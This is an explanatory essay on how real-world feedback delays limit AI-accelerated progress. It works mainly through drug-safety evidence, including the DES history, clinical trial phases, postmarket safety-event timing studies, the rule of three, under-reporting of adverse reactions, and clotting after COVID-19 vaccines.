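# How Real-World Feedback Delays Could Limit AI-Accelerated Progress

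## What is a real-world feedback delay, and when is it irreducible?

A real-world feedback delay is the time between taking an action in the world and reliably learning its effects. The action might be giving a patient a drug, sowing a new crop variety or fitting a redesigned part to an aircraft. Forecasts of very fast progress driven by artificial intelligence (AI) depend partly on how long these delays are, because a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for the patient to age or the crop to ripen. The delays vary enormously between fields, as a recent mathematical proof and a drug from the 1940s show.

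On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the spacing of the prime numbers. AI models from Anthropic had produced the proof, about 17 million lines long, in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logged the checks as they finished that day. One independent checking program accepted the full proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, though compiling the code took longer. The maintainers of Lean and its main library certified the result the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

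Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to pregnant women from 1940 to prevent miscarriage. According to the National Cancer Institute's fact sheet *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, studies in the 1950s showed that it did not work, and its use declined but did not stop. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer of the cervix and vagina in young women whose mothers had taken it. About 1 in 1,000 of these daughters developed the cancer, some 40 times the usual risk. The US Food and Drug Administration then told doctors not to give DES to pregnant women, but doctors in Europe kept prescribing it until 1978. Researchers are still studying the grandchildren of women who took DES, and have so far seen too few cases to draw firm conclusions about cancer or birth defects.

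### Five parts of a delay

A feedback delay has five parts:

1. Thinking and design: forming a hypothesis, designing the molecule or the component, planning the test, and analysing the results when they arrive.
2. Making and organising: synthesising the drug, breeding the laboratory animals, building the instruments, signing up the hospitals.
3. Waiting for exposure: enough patients have to take the drug, or enough aircraft have to fly with the part.
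4. Waiting for the effect to appear. Where the effect is a harm to a patient, this wait is the latency of harm, the time between a person's exposure and the appearance of the harm in that person.
5. Institutional decision: ethics committees, funders and regulators have to say yes, and later somebody may have to decide on a warning.

The parts of a feedback delay overlap, so the total is usually shorter than their sum. In a trial, for example, the first patients may already show effects while hospitals are still enrolling the last.

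More intelligence directly speeds up thinking and design. The biologist Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, gives the example of Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse that identified a candidate treatment for a leading cause of blindness. Robin took hours to do the reading, hypothesis refinement and data interpretation that would normally take a research team weeks or months. But Blekhman argues that most of the time in research goes to other steps, and that current AI improves almost none of them. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, recruiting participants for a clinical study takes years, and some strains of mice must grow old before researchers can get a first meaningful reading.

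That judgement applies better to waiting than to making, organising and deciding, because people can speed up those three if they set out to. Blekhman's own best example is Capable, a San Francisco startup that announced a laboratory able to go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the platform's six modules does drug design with AI. The company got its speed largely by building an animal facility in-house, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. These steps sped up organisation and institutional decisions, and an advanced AI could presumably help to plan them, though someone still had to build the facility. How soon the company can get an answer also depends on the question. A test in a mouse can show within a day whether a compound has reached the animal's blood, but not whether it causes tumours in old age.

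Intelligence can speed up exposure indirectly, for instance by finding eligible patients sooner or by designing a trial that needs fewer of them. The wait for the effect is the hardest to shorten, because once a person has taken a drug, the effect appears only when the body produces it. The only ways to know sooner are to predict the effect or to measure something that comes earlier.

### How a drug reaches the market, and what follows

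Much of the evidence on long feedback delays comes from medicine, so it helps to know how drugs are tested. After laboratory and animal tests, a developer applies to the FDA for permission to test the drug in people, and the agency has 30 days to review the application. The drug then goes through three phases of trials before approval, and sometimes a fourth afterward. The figures below come from *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research.

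| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Side effects, early evidence of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, less common side effects | 25–30% |
| 4 (after approval) | Several thousand | Varies | Safety in wider use | Does not apply |

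Therefore, the three phases before approval together last about two to seven years, not counting the gaps between them. Multiplying the FDA's rates shows that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 pass phase 3.

A phase 3 trial usually compares the drug with an existing treatment or a placebo (a dummy treatment). According to the Merck Manual, a medical reference work, it is also meant to reveal good and bad effects that the smaller phases may have missed. If the results are good enough, the developer submits them in a new drug application. The FDA approves the drug if it judges that the benefits outweigh the known risks for a stated use, and the developer may then sell it.

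Post-marketing surveillance is the monitoring of a drug or device for unknown harms after it goes on sale. Its sources include reports from doctors and patients, health records and phase 4 trials. Analysts look for a signal, a pattern suggesting that a product may cause a harm, which still needs confirmation. When the evidence is strong enough, the FDA can issue a safety communication to doctors and the public, or require a boxed warning, the most prominent safety warning on a US drug label. In the worst cases, the drug is withdrawn from the market. The term "postmarket safety event" covers safety communications, new boxed warnings and withdrawals for safety reasons.

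### What makes a delay irreducible

An irreducible delay is the part of a feedback delay that remains however much intelligence, money or staff anyone applies. Its length depends on the question being asked, even for the same drug and the same patients. For example, a drug for brittle bones may raise bone density within a year or two. Bone density here is a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that a trial uses in place of the outcome that matters. Fractures take longer to count, and learning the side effects of ten years' use takes ten years.

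DES had several irreducible delays for this reason. The daughters had to grow up before their cancer appeared. Nobody could measure their risk of breast cancer after age 40 until about 1980, when the oldest daughters reached that age, and the youngest, born in 1972, reached it in 2012. But biology does not explain why doctors began prescribing the drug in 1940 and learned only in the 1950s that it was useless, since each pregnancy showed within nine months whether it had ended in miscarriage. Nor was the delay irreducible when European doctors kept prescribing DES for seven years after the American warning, because the finding was already public.

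How long an answer takes also depends on the standard of proof. According to the National Cancer Institute, a 2006 US study found that the daughters' risk of breast cancer after 40 was about twice that of comparable women, and a 2011 study found nearly the same. A 2010 European study found no difference, and a follow-up in 2019 found that the risk had fallen over time. One good study was available in 2006, but anyone who requires the studies to agree is still waiting.

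What holds a delay in place may be physical, statistical or chosen, and the remedies differ.

A pregnancy lasts nine months, a physical limit that adding doctors doesn't change. Even in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a hopeful essay on what AI could achieve, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, accepts that experiments on cells and animals may take an irreducible amount of time. But a physical limit applies to a particular process, and researchers can sometimes find a faster process that answers nearly the same question. For example, the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences developed a rodent model of exposure to the drug DES before birth, which has helped replicate and predict the drug's harms. A mouse generation takes only a few months, so results come sooner than they would in humans, but researchers must judge how far those results apply to women.

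Statistical limits arise because detecting rare events requires observing many people. Suppose that a drug causes a serious illness in 1 of every 1,000 people who take it. In a phase 3 trial of 3,000 people, half of them on a placebo, one or two cases would appear on average, which is hard to distinguish from chance unless the illness is otherwise almost unknown. Following more people can shorten this kind of delay. The National Cancer Institute reported that the first systematic follow-up of a large group of DES daughters covered 4,500 women from 1978 through 1992 and found three cases of the cancer, or one every five years. Among 45,000 women with the same risk, a case would have appeared about every six months. More money and better organisation can speed up detection in this way until there are no more exposed people to find, but they can't shorten latency. A million people who took a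 drug for the first time last month provide no direct evidence about its effects in the tenth year.

Other limits come from human choices. If a regulator requires two years of follow-up before approval, the trial lasts at least two years, even if the benefit was plain after six months. According to the FDA guide, a developer must have adequate data from two large controlled trials before applying to market a drug. The two trials can run at the same time, so this requirement may increase the number of patients and the expense more than the time needed.

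An agency can decide to change such rules, but most of the time saved would not come from faster feedback. Dropping a two-year rule brings the drug to patients sooner, but second-year effects still take two years to observe, now in ordinary patients instead of trial participants. An 18-month grant review, by contrast, involves no physical wait, and Blekhman argues that funding a proposal within four weeks of submission would save years. Real delays are usually a mix of these kinds. A trial in a rare disease may last four years because patients are scarce, the disease progresses slowly and the regulator requires data on a particular outcome. An estimate of how much time AI could save has to separate these causes.

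### Takeoff, and why the question is live now

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how fast it will be. Feedback delays are relevant because they may slow the process of turning an AI system's ideas into working medicines and machines.

As of December 2026, AI is moving very fast where people or software can check answers quickly. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics articles, and its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls someone at a dinner wondering whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years off; news of the proof came the next morning. People still have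 to confirm that the Lean code states the theorem that the article announces. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with such code, it does not, by the count in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). But that work consists of reading, which AI may also speed up. A drug that patients first take this month, however, cannot have a ten-year safety record before December 2036.

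## How long do harms from approved drugs take to come to light?

When a new drug in the United States turns out to have a safety problem, the first official response typically comes about four years after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, including 183 conventional pharmaceuticals and 39 biologics, which are medicines such as antibodies that come from living cells. It tracked them until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years.

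By then the researchers had counted 123 postmarket safety events: 61 new boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The events affected 71 drugs, or 32%, and the median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years. Drug Discovery Trends' *One in three drugs found to pose safety risks post FDA approval* lists the withdrawn drugs as the arthritis drug Bextra and the bowel drug Zelnorm, which both posed cardiovascular risks, and the psoriasis drug Raptiva, which raised the risk of a rare and fatal brain infection.

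After adjustment for other characteristics, the event rate was 3.8 times as high for psychiatric drugs, 2.2 times as high for drugs with accelerated approval (which the FDA grants based on a surrogate endpoint), and 1.9 times as high both for biologics and for drugs approved close to the agency's deadline for a decision. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate, so a quick review was not in itself associated with more events. Fricker, a reporter for the cancer news site ecancer, writes that psychiatric drugs were the most likely to have an event, at 60%, and drugs for cancer and blood diseases the least likely, at 21.4%. A high rate can reflect wide use or close monitoring as well as a more dangerous drug.

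### What the 4.2 years measures

The median of 4.2 years covers only the 71 affected drugs, since the other 151 had no event. An estimated 30.8% of drugs had any event within ten years of approval, so the median does not mean that half of new drugs run into a problem within 4.2 years. Among the affected drugs, the middle half had their first event between 2.5 and 6.0 years after approval, and a quarter took more than six years.

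These numbers give a rough estimate of how likely a drug with a clean record is to have a safety event later. About 36 of the 222 drugs had an event within 4.2 years of approval, which left 186 without one. About 35 of those 186, or 19%, had one later. At six years, about 169 drugs still had no event, and 18 of them, or 11%, later had one. The true percentages must be somewhat higher, because follow-up ended for the most recently approved drugs soon after their sixth year.

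A later cohort of 560 drugs, followed to the end of 2024 in *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions*, fits this pattern. Among those approved before late March 2008, 20.7% had a safety action within five years, which is between the older study's implied shares of 16% at 4.2 years and 24% at six years. Across the whole cohort, 23.2% had a safety action, a lower share than in the older study. Median follow-up was about the same in both studies, so shorter observation probably explains only part of the drop. Newer drugs may be safer, or the FDA may have issued fewer warnings about them.

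The 4.2 years also covers only the first event, and a drug's other harms can take much longer to emerge. For cancer drugs, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) looked at 52 drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 and found a safety action for 69% of them, after a median of 2.2 years. The share is higher and the time shorter than in Downing's study mostly because the researchers also counted ordinary additions to the "warnings and precautions" section of the label, which 33 of the 52 drugs received, while only six received a new boxed warning.

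Labels keep gaining warnings after the first change. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* (Stefanovski, Manevski et al., 2025) examined 37 cancer drugs that had been on the market for at least ten years. The average label carried 5.1 serious safety warnings at approval and 8.5 ten years later. At least one new warning appeared five or more years after approval for 81% of the drugs, and more than ten years after approval for 24%. New warnings became less frequent over time, and only two drugs received a new boxed warning after year five.

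### A longer record

Most drugs remain in use after twelve years, so longer follow-up matters. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) covered 548 drugs approved from 1975 to 1999, excluding biologics. Lasser and colleagues searched 26 annual volumes of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a compendium of US drug labels, for boxed warnings that were absent when a drug first appeared there. Forty-five drugs acquired a new boxed warning and 16 left the market for safety reasons. Five did both, so 56 drugs (10.2%) were affected in total.

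Nevertheless, the researchers put the chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal over 25 years at 20%, about twice the raw share. The difference arises because most of the drugs had not yet been on sale for anything like 25 years. A drug approved in 1998 counts in the raw share as free of problems after a year or two on the market. Lasser and colleagues corrected for this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the share of drugs still free of events at time *t* as

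S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each time up to *t* at which an event occurred. Here *n* is the number of drugs still under observation and free of events just before that time, and *d* is the number that then have one. Each drug therefore counts only for the years in which somebody could have seen a problem.

Suppose that 100 drugs are on the market, half of them for 20 years and half for 10. In their first 10 years, 10 of the 100 receive a warning, five from each half. Only the older half has been on the market for a second decade, during which 5 of its remaining 45 drugs receive a warning. The raw share of drugs with a warning is 15%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 1 − (90/100 × 40/45), or 20%, which is a better estimate of a new drug's chance of receiving a warning within 20 years.

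Half of the 81 label changes and withdrawals in the study came within seven years of approval. Withdrawals came sooner, half of them within two years. The seven-year figure is longer than Downing's 4.2 years partly because Lasser and colleagues left out safety communications and counted every new boxed warning, including a drug's second or third. The delays varied widely. According to Lasser and colleagues' drug-by-drug tables, the painkiller benoxaprofen was withdrawn within four months of approval because of jaundice, while the stimulant pemoline did not get a boxed warning about liver damage until 22.9 years after approval. The FDA responded that the analysis overstated the problem, according to the newsletter article *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002).

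Lasser and others later extended the record to 748 drugs approved through 2009. The Hospitalist reported that half of all boxed warnings in this longer record appeared after a drug had been on the market for 12 years. The earlier figure was seven years, partly because it included withdrawals, which tend to come early. A longer record also gives long delays time to show up.

### Drugs that left the market

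Withdrawals allow a closer look at the delay, because researchers can often trace when somebody first reported the harm. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, collected withdrawals from around the world, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. For each product they searched the medical literature for the earliest report of the reaction that led to its removal. The median time was 8 years from launch to first report, 6 years from first report to first withdrawal, and 18 years from launch to first withdrawal. For products launched after 1960, the medians were 4, 3 and 10 years. (The parts don't add up to the whole because the product in the middle of one ranking is usually not in the middle of another.)

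This split helps in judging how much of the delay is irreducible. By the time of the first report, the harm had usually appeared in at least one patient, so the latency period was over for that person. Doctors and regulators still had to find more cases, establish the cause and decide what to do. For products launched after 1960, this stage took a median of three years, nearly as long as the four years before it. Some of that time was still spent waiting, for example for more patients to fall ill. But doctors and regulators often acted without strong evidence. In 71% of all withdrawals, the best evidence available was case reports, which describe individual patients.

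The ten-year figure also understates the delay for many patients, because it measures the time from launch to the first withdrawal in any country. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

Canadian data give a much shorter interval. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, found that 22 of 528 drugs approved in Canada from 1990 through 2009 had left the market by October 2013, after a median of 1,271 days, or about 3.5 years. Eleven of the 22 had first received a serious safety warning, a median of 907 days after approval, and were withdrawn a median of 329 days after the warning. The shortest interval was 231 days, for the antipsychotic remoxipride, and the longest was more than 21 years, for synthetic salmon calcitonin, a bone drug that Canada withdrew because of cancers. The gap between 3.5 and ten years is probably mainly because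 Lexchin's study covered each drug for less than 24 years, and some for less than four, while Onakpoya and colleagues could include delays of half a century.

Withdrawn drugs are a small and unusual group. They made up about 4% of the drugs in Lexchin's study and 3% in the original one by Lasser and colleagues. Their harms were bad enough to outweigh the benefits, and a sudden liver failure may be easier to notice than a slow rise in heart disease. Withdrawals are therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to discover harms that end in a warning. Not every withdrawal is made for safety reasons, either. In *US postmarketed drug removals*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) counted 166 drugs removed from the US market since 1955. The FDA banned 78 of them, and manufacturers discontinued the other 88. Side effects contributed to the commercial decision to discontinue some of those 88, and manufacturers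 often gave no exact reason. For similar reasons, the economics paper *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* proposed boxed warnings as a better measure than withdrawals.

The most selective study found the longest delays. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* (Bennett, Hoque and colleagues, 2020) examined 15 drugs and one device with very serious reactions that clinicians published between 1997 and 2019. The median time from approval to the first report was 7.5 years. For the 13 drugs that received a boxed or other warning, the warning came a median of 7.5 years after that report. Seven products left the market, a median of five years after the report. The researchers found their cases by asking colleagues, and included only products with more than $1 billion in sales and either $1 billion in legal settlements or 1,000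 injured patients. A drug whose harm surfaces within months will rarely reach those totals, so the medians show how long the worst cases have lasted and do not generalize to all drugs.

### Has detection become faster?

Onakpoya and colleagues found that the more recently a product was launched, the sooner the first report of its harm appeared, which they attributed mainly to better monitoring. But part of this trend is an artefact, because their data include only products withdrawn by 2013. A product launched in 2003 could be included only if it was withdrawn within about ten years, while one launched in 1960 could be included even with a delay of 50 years.

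A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a third of withdrawals come two years after launch, a third after ten years and a third after 20. A researcher who collects withdrawals in 2014 sees all three kinds for drugs launched in 1990, with an average delay of nearly 11 years. For drugs launched in 2000, the 20-year withdrawals have yet to happen, so the average is six years. For drugs launched in 2010, it is two years. The average delay appears to have fallen by four fifths, although the true delays have not changed. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about the low recall rates of devices cleared from 2020 to 2023 in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*.

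The interval between first report and withdrawal did not consistently shorten for drugs launched after 1960, even though the same artefact should have made it appear to shrink. So the stage that depends most on investigation and decision probably did not speed up, and may have slowed down.

Launch dates can distort the intervals in another way. ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs, are unsafe in pregnancy, and the tables by Lasser and colleagues list how long each drug took to get a boxed warning about this risk. Captopril, approved in 1981, took 11.7 years, enalapril 7.0, lisinopril 5.0, and benazepril, approved in 1991, only 1.5. All four intervals end with the 1993 edition of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*. Benazepril's interval was short because the drug was approved shortly before a warning that applied to the whole class, and much of the experience behind that warning must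 have come from patients on the older drugs.

A fair comparison of older and newer drugs gives both the same number of years for problems to appear, or corrects for the difference. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compared drugs approved before and after a 1992 US law meant to speed up approvals. Over up to 16 years of follow-up, drugs approved after the law had 26.7 new boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs, compared with 21.2 per 100 for those approved before it. The researchers could not establish that the law caused the difference. Another comparison used the cohort of 560 drugs to examine a 2007 law designed to strengthen risk monitoring. The first safety action came somewhat sooner for drugs approved after that law, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to AJMC, a managed care journal. These comparisons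 provide little evidence that the delay from approval to official action has shortened much.

### Vaccines and medical devices

Vaccines have a reassuring safety record. I.M. Matters' *Comprehensive study finds vaccines remarkably safe* (2020) describes a review of 57 vaccines that the FDA approved from 1996 through 2015. The review found 58 safety-related label changes across 25 of the vaccines, including one withdrawal. The most common change restricted use in certain groups, such as people with weakened immune systems. The next most common concerned allergies, mostly to latex in the packaging. Post-marketing surveillance led to just under half of the changes. The counts don't measure how long the problems took to emerge.

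Faults in medical devices tend to surface sooner than harms from drugs. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 903 devices that use AI, most of them in radiology. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, a median of 458 days after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance. After adjusting for unequal follow-up, it estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five.

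How quickly a fault comes to light depends largely on what kind it is. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 109 of 182 recalls concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. A hospital can check a reading against another test as soon as the device produces it, without waiting for a disease to develop. Other devices can have delays more like those of drugs. Dhawan and colleagues list a 2024 recall of sutures with a hole in their packaging, but also a 2019 recall of a breast tissue expander because its textured surface was associated with a lymphoma.

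Devices also provide the clearest example of how studying only failed products can mislead researchers. Most US devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. High-risk devices such as pacemakers need premarket approval, which involves a clinical trial. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed all 28,556 devices that entered the market from 2008 through 2017. It found that 12.6% of 510(k) devices had been recalled nine years after entering the market, against 32.0% of devices with premarket approval. Earlier researchers had concluded that the 510(k) route was riskier because nearly all recalls involve 510(k) devices. Those devices accounted for 97% of recalls in the 2021 study, but they also made up 99% of the devices.

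### What the dates leave out

Intervals that end in a warning or withdrawal measure how long it took somebody to act, which can be longer than it took to detect the harm. The harm may have begun with the first patients, and it may have been known before the drug was approved. Lasser and colleagues note that trials had linked the bowel drug alosetron to ischaemic colitis, an injury to the gut from poor blood flow, before the FDA approved it. The drug left the market within the year because of that condition. In Canada, valdecoxib (Bextra) and another drug received serious warnings 20 days after approval, and Lexchin asks whether the regulator was really unaware of the problems when it approved the drugs. A warning may also reach similar drugs at different times. In 1983, 1985 and 1987, three beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, received the same boxed warning about stopping treatment abruptly.

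Harms that nobody has recognised are missing from every dataset, which makes delays look shorter than they are. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that the FDA's voluntary reporting system receives fewer than 10% of adverse reactions. A harm can still come to light when few cases are reported, but a reaction that resembles a common illness or takes decades to appear could easily be missed. If a study had followed the pregnancy drug DES from its first prescriptions for as long as Downing's median follow-up, it would have ended around 1952, almost two decades before anyone linked the drug to cancer in the patients' daughters.

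The table gives the main intervals, with interquartile ranges where the researchers reported them.

| Study | Products measured | Interval | Median in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 71 affected US drugs, out of 222 | Approval to first safety event | 4.2 (2.5–6.0) |
| Lasser and colleagues | 56 affected US drugs, out of 548 | Approval to each new boxed warning or withdrawal | 7 |
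| Onakpoya and colleagues | Withdrawn products launched after 1960, worldwide | Launch to first report of the harm | 4 (1–10) |
| | | First report to first withdrawal | 3 (0–8) |
| | | Launch to first withdrawal | 10 (3–19) |
| Lexchin | 22 drugs withdrawn in Canada, out of 528 | Approval to withdrawal | 3.5 (1.9–7.9) |
| Bennett and colleagues | 16 products chosen for very serious harms | Approval to first report | 7.5 (3–13) |
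| | 13 of these, with new warnings | First report to warning | 7.5 (5–11) |
| | 7 of these, withdrawn | First report to withdrawal | 5 (4–6) |

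## Why does it take years to detect a harm?

Doctors and regulators usually learn of a drug's harm in seven steps. People have to start taking the drug, and the harm has to develop in some of them. A doctor then has to suspect the drug, and somebody has to report the case. Analysts must notice that such reports are accumulating, and researchers must confirm that the illness is more common among users than it would be without the drug. Finally, the regulator has to act. Any of these steps can take years. Which steps are slow depends mostly on how rare the harm is, how soon it follows the drug, and how common the same illness is without the drug.

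### What a clean trial can rule out

In a trial before approval, investigators watch every participant, so recognition and reporting are rarely the problem. The main limit is size. Suppose that a drug harms a share *p* of the people who take it. The chance that *n* people all escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that still fits a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

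(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 people take a drug and none has liver failure, the true risk could still be 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. When no cases appear among n people, the true risk could still be about 3 in n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. If a drug harms 1 user in 10,000, about 30,000 people must take it for a 95% chance of at least one case. *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* gives a range of 30,000 to 50,000, with the higher number for 99% confidence.

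Few drugs are tested on enough people to reveal a rare harm before they go on sale. In *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013) counted how many people had taken each of 200 drugs before the European Union approved it between 2000 and 2010. The median was 1,708 people for ordinary drugs and 438 for drugs for rare diseases. By the rule of three, a harm that appears in none of 1,708 people could still affect as many as 1 in 570.

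There is even less evidence on long-term use, because those counts include everyone who took even a single dose. Under international guidelines, only 100 people need to take a drug for a year before approval, even if patients will use it for decades. If none of the 100 is harmed, the risk of harm in the first year could still be 3%. For 49 of the 84 drugs meant for chronic use, fewer than 1,000 people had taken the drug for a year.

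Finding no cases of an illness in a drug's trials is especially weak evidence of safety when the illness is normally very rare. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months each, or 3,000 person-years in total, without a case of liver failure. The upper bound on the rate of liver failure is then 1 case per 1,000 person-years. If the normal rate is 1 per 100,000, the drug could multiply the risk a hundredfold without a case appearing in the trials.

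When the illness is common, the difficulty is telling the drug's cases from the others. Let *b* be the risk without the drug and *d* the extra risk that the drug adds. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × (2b + d) / d²

If 1 person in 1,000 falls ill without the drug and the drug adds another 1 in 1,000, a trial needs about 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 in all, to detect the increase. Duijnhoven and colleagues give the same group size. If the illness never occurred without the drug, the same extra risk would probably produce a visible case among 3,000 users. Smaller relative increases are harder to detect. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by an estimated 43%, from a base of about 36 per 10,000 patients, and Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate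 that a trial would have needed about 30,000 people per group to show it.

### Recognition, reporting and signals

After launch, many more people take the drug, but nobody monitors each of them. A doctor has to connect the illness with the drug, which is easy when a patient's skin blisters a few days after the first tablet and hard when a 70-year-old has a heart attack. Duijnhoven and colleagues note that voluntary reports can reveal rare reactions but not common illnesses that develop slowly.

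Even when doctors recognise a reaction, they seldom report it. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. A median of 94% had not, and the figure was 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin detaches, is hard to miss and often fatal, yet Canada's reporting programme received only 4% of 674 episodes over six years, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Reporting rates vary widely between places, and the same review describes an Australian hospital that reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* treats the true extent of under-reporting as unknown.

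Much of this loss is avoidable. Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious reactions, but Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, found that four Swiss hospitals had been sending about 18 reports a year. They estimated that drug reactions caused roughly 500 admissions a year at these hospitals. By searching diagnosis codes, they found and reported 200 such admissions from a period of six months or less. Checking a record took a median of one minute, and preparing a report took eight. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, cite an earlier review that linked under-reporting to professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

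Analysts then look for a signal in the reports. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, is the share of a drug's reports that mention a given reaction, divided by the same share for all other drugs. If 3 of 300 reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1 in 500 reports about other drugs, the ratio is 5. A common threshold for a signal is a ratio above 2, at least three reports, and a statistical test suggesting that the excess isn't chance.

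Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, applied this measure and two similar ones to six drugs in the FDA's database. Reactions already on the label produced a signal 2 to 10 months after launch, while those not on the label took 18 to 44 months. One cause was slow reporting. For the antibiotic telithromycin, the median time between a patient's liver injury and the FDA receiving a report was 327.5 days before the agency issued a warning and 16 days afterward. Hashiguchi and colleagues estimate that if reports had always arrived within 15 days, the signal would have appeared 9 to 11 months after launch instead of 18 to 23.

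The FDA warned about pancreatitis with the diabetes drug exenatide in October 2007, but none of the three statistical measures showed a signal until 2008. For the three drugs with new reactions, label changes followed the FDA's first warnings by two to five months. These are probably favourable cases, since the researchers chose reactions that had drawn heavy media coverage and left out slow harms such as cancer.

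### A worked example

Suppose a drug harms 1 in 10,000 users soon after they start taking it, and 100,000 people start each year. The drug then harms ten people a year. If doctors report a tenth of cases, the regulator receives one report a year and needs three years to reach the usual threshold of three reports. A vaccine with the same risk, given to ten million people in a single month, harms 1,000 of them and produces about 100 reports almost at once.

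Now suppose that the harm takes ten years to develop. The regulator receives the third report about the drug after 13 years, and the first reports about the vaccine after ten. In general, if *N* people start a product each year, *p* is the risk, *r* is the share of cases that doctors report and *L* is the latency in years, the time until the *k*th report is about

L + k / (N × p × r)

Adding users or improving reporting shortens only the second term. Rapid uptake also exposes many people to the product before the first warning. When the harm appears quickly, the drug has injured about 30 people by its third report, while the vaccine has injured 1,000.

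### Clotting after COVID-19 vaccines

The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines use a modified adenovirus to carry a coronavirus gene into the body's cells. In rare cases they led to clots, often in the veins of the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. *VITT Pathophysiology* puts the frequency at 3 to 15 cases per million first doses, and *Vaccine-Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia (VITT)* puts it at 10 to 20 per million recipients. *Risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID‐19 vaccination* (Higgins, Andrews and colleagues, 2022) gives a British rate of 15.1 per million first doses for AstraZeneca's vaccine. At that rate, a trial would have to vaccinate about 200,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, far more than any trial before approval enrols.

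Health services found within weeks that AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine might cause severe clotting. Norway began using the vaccine in the second week of February 2021, mainly for health workers under 65, and stopped on 11 March after 132,488 first doses. Within two weeks, doctors there saw five cases of severe clotting in the brain and one in the abdomen, all in previously healthy people, as *Vaccine Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia* describes. Austria suspended one batch on 7 March, and British authorities acknowledged "a possible link" and issued new guidance on 7 April, according to *Association of cerebral venous thrombosis with recent COVID-19 vaccination*.

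Huge numbers of people had received the vaccine at nearly the same time, and the clots mostly appeared 5 to 30 days after the dose. The condition was also so unusual that a few cases stood out.

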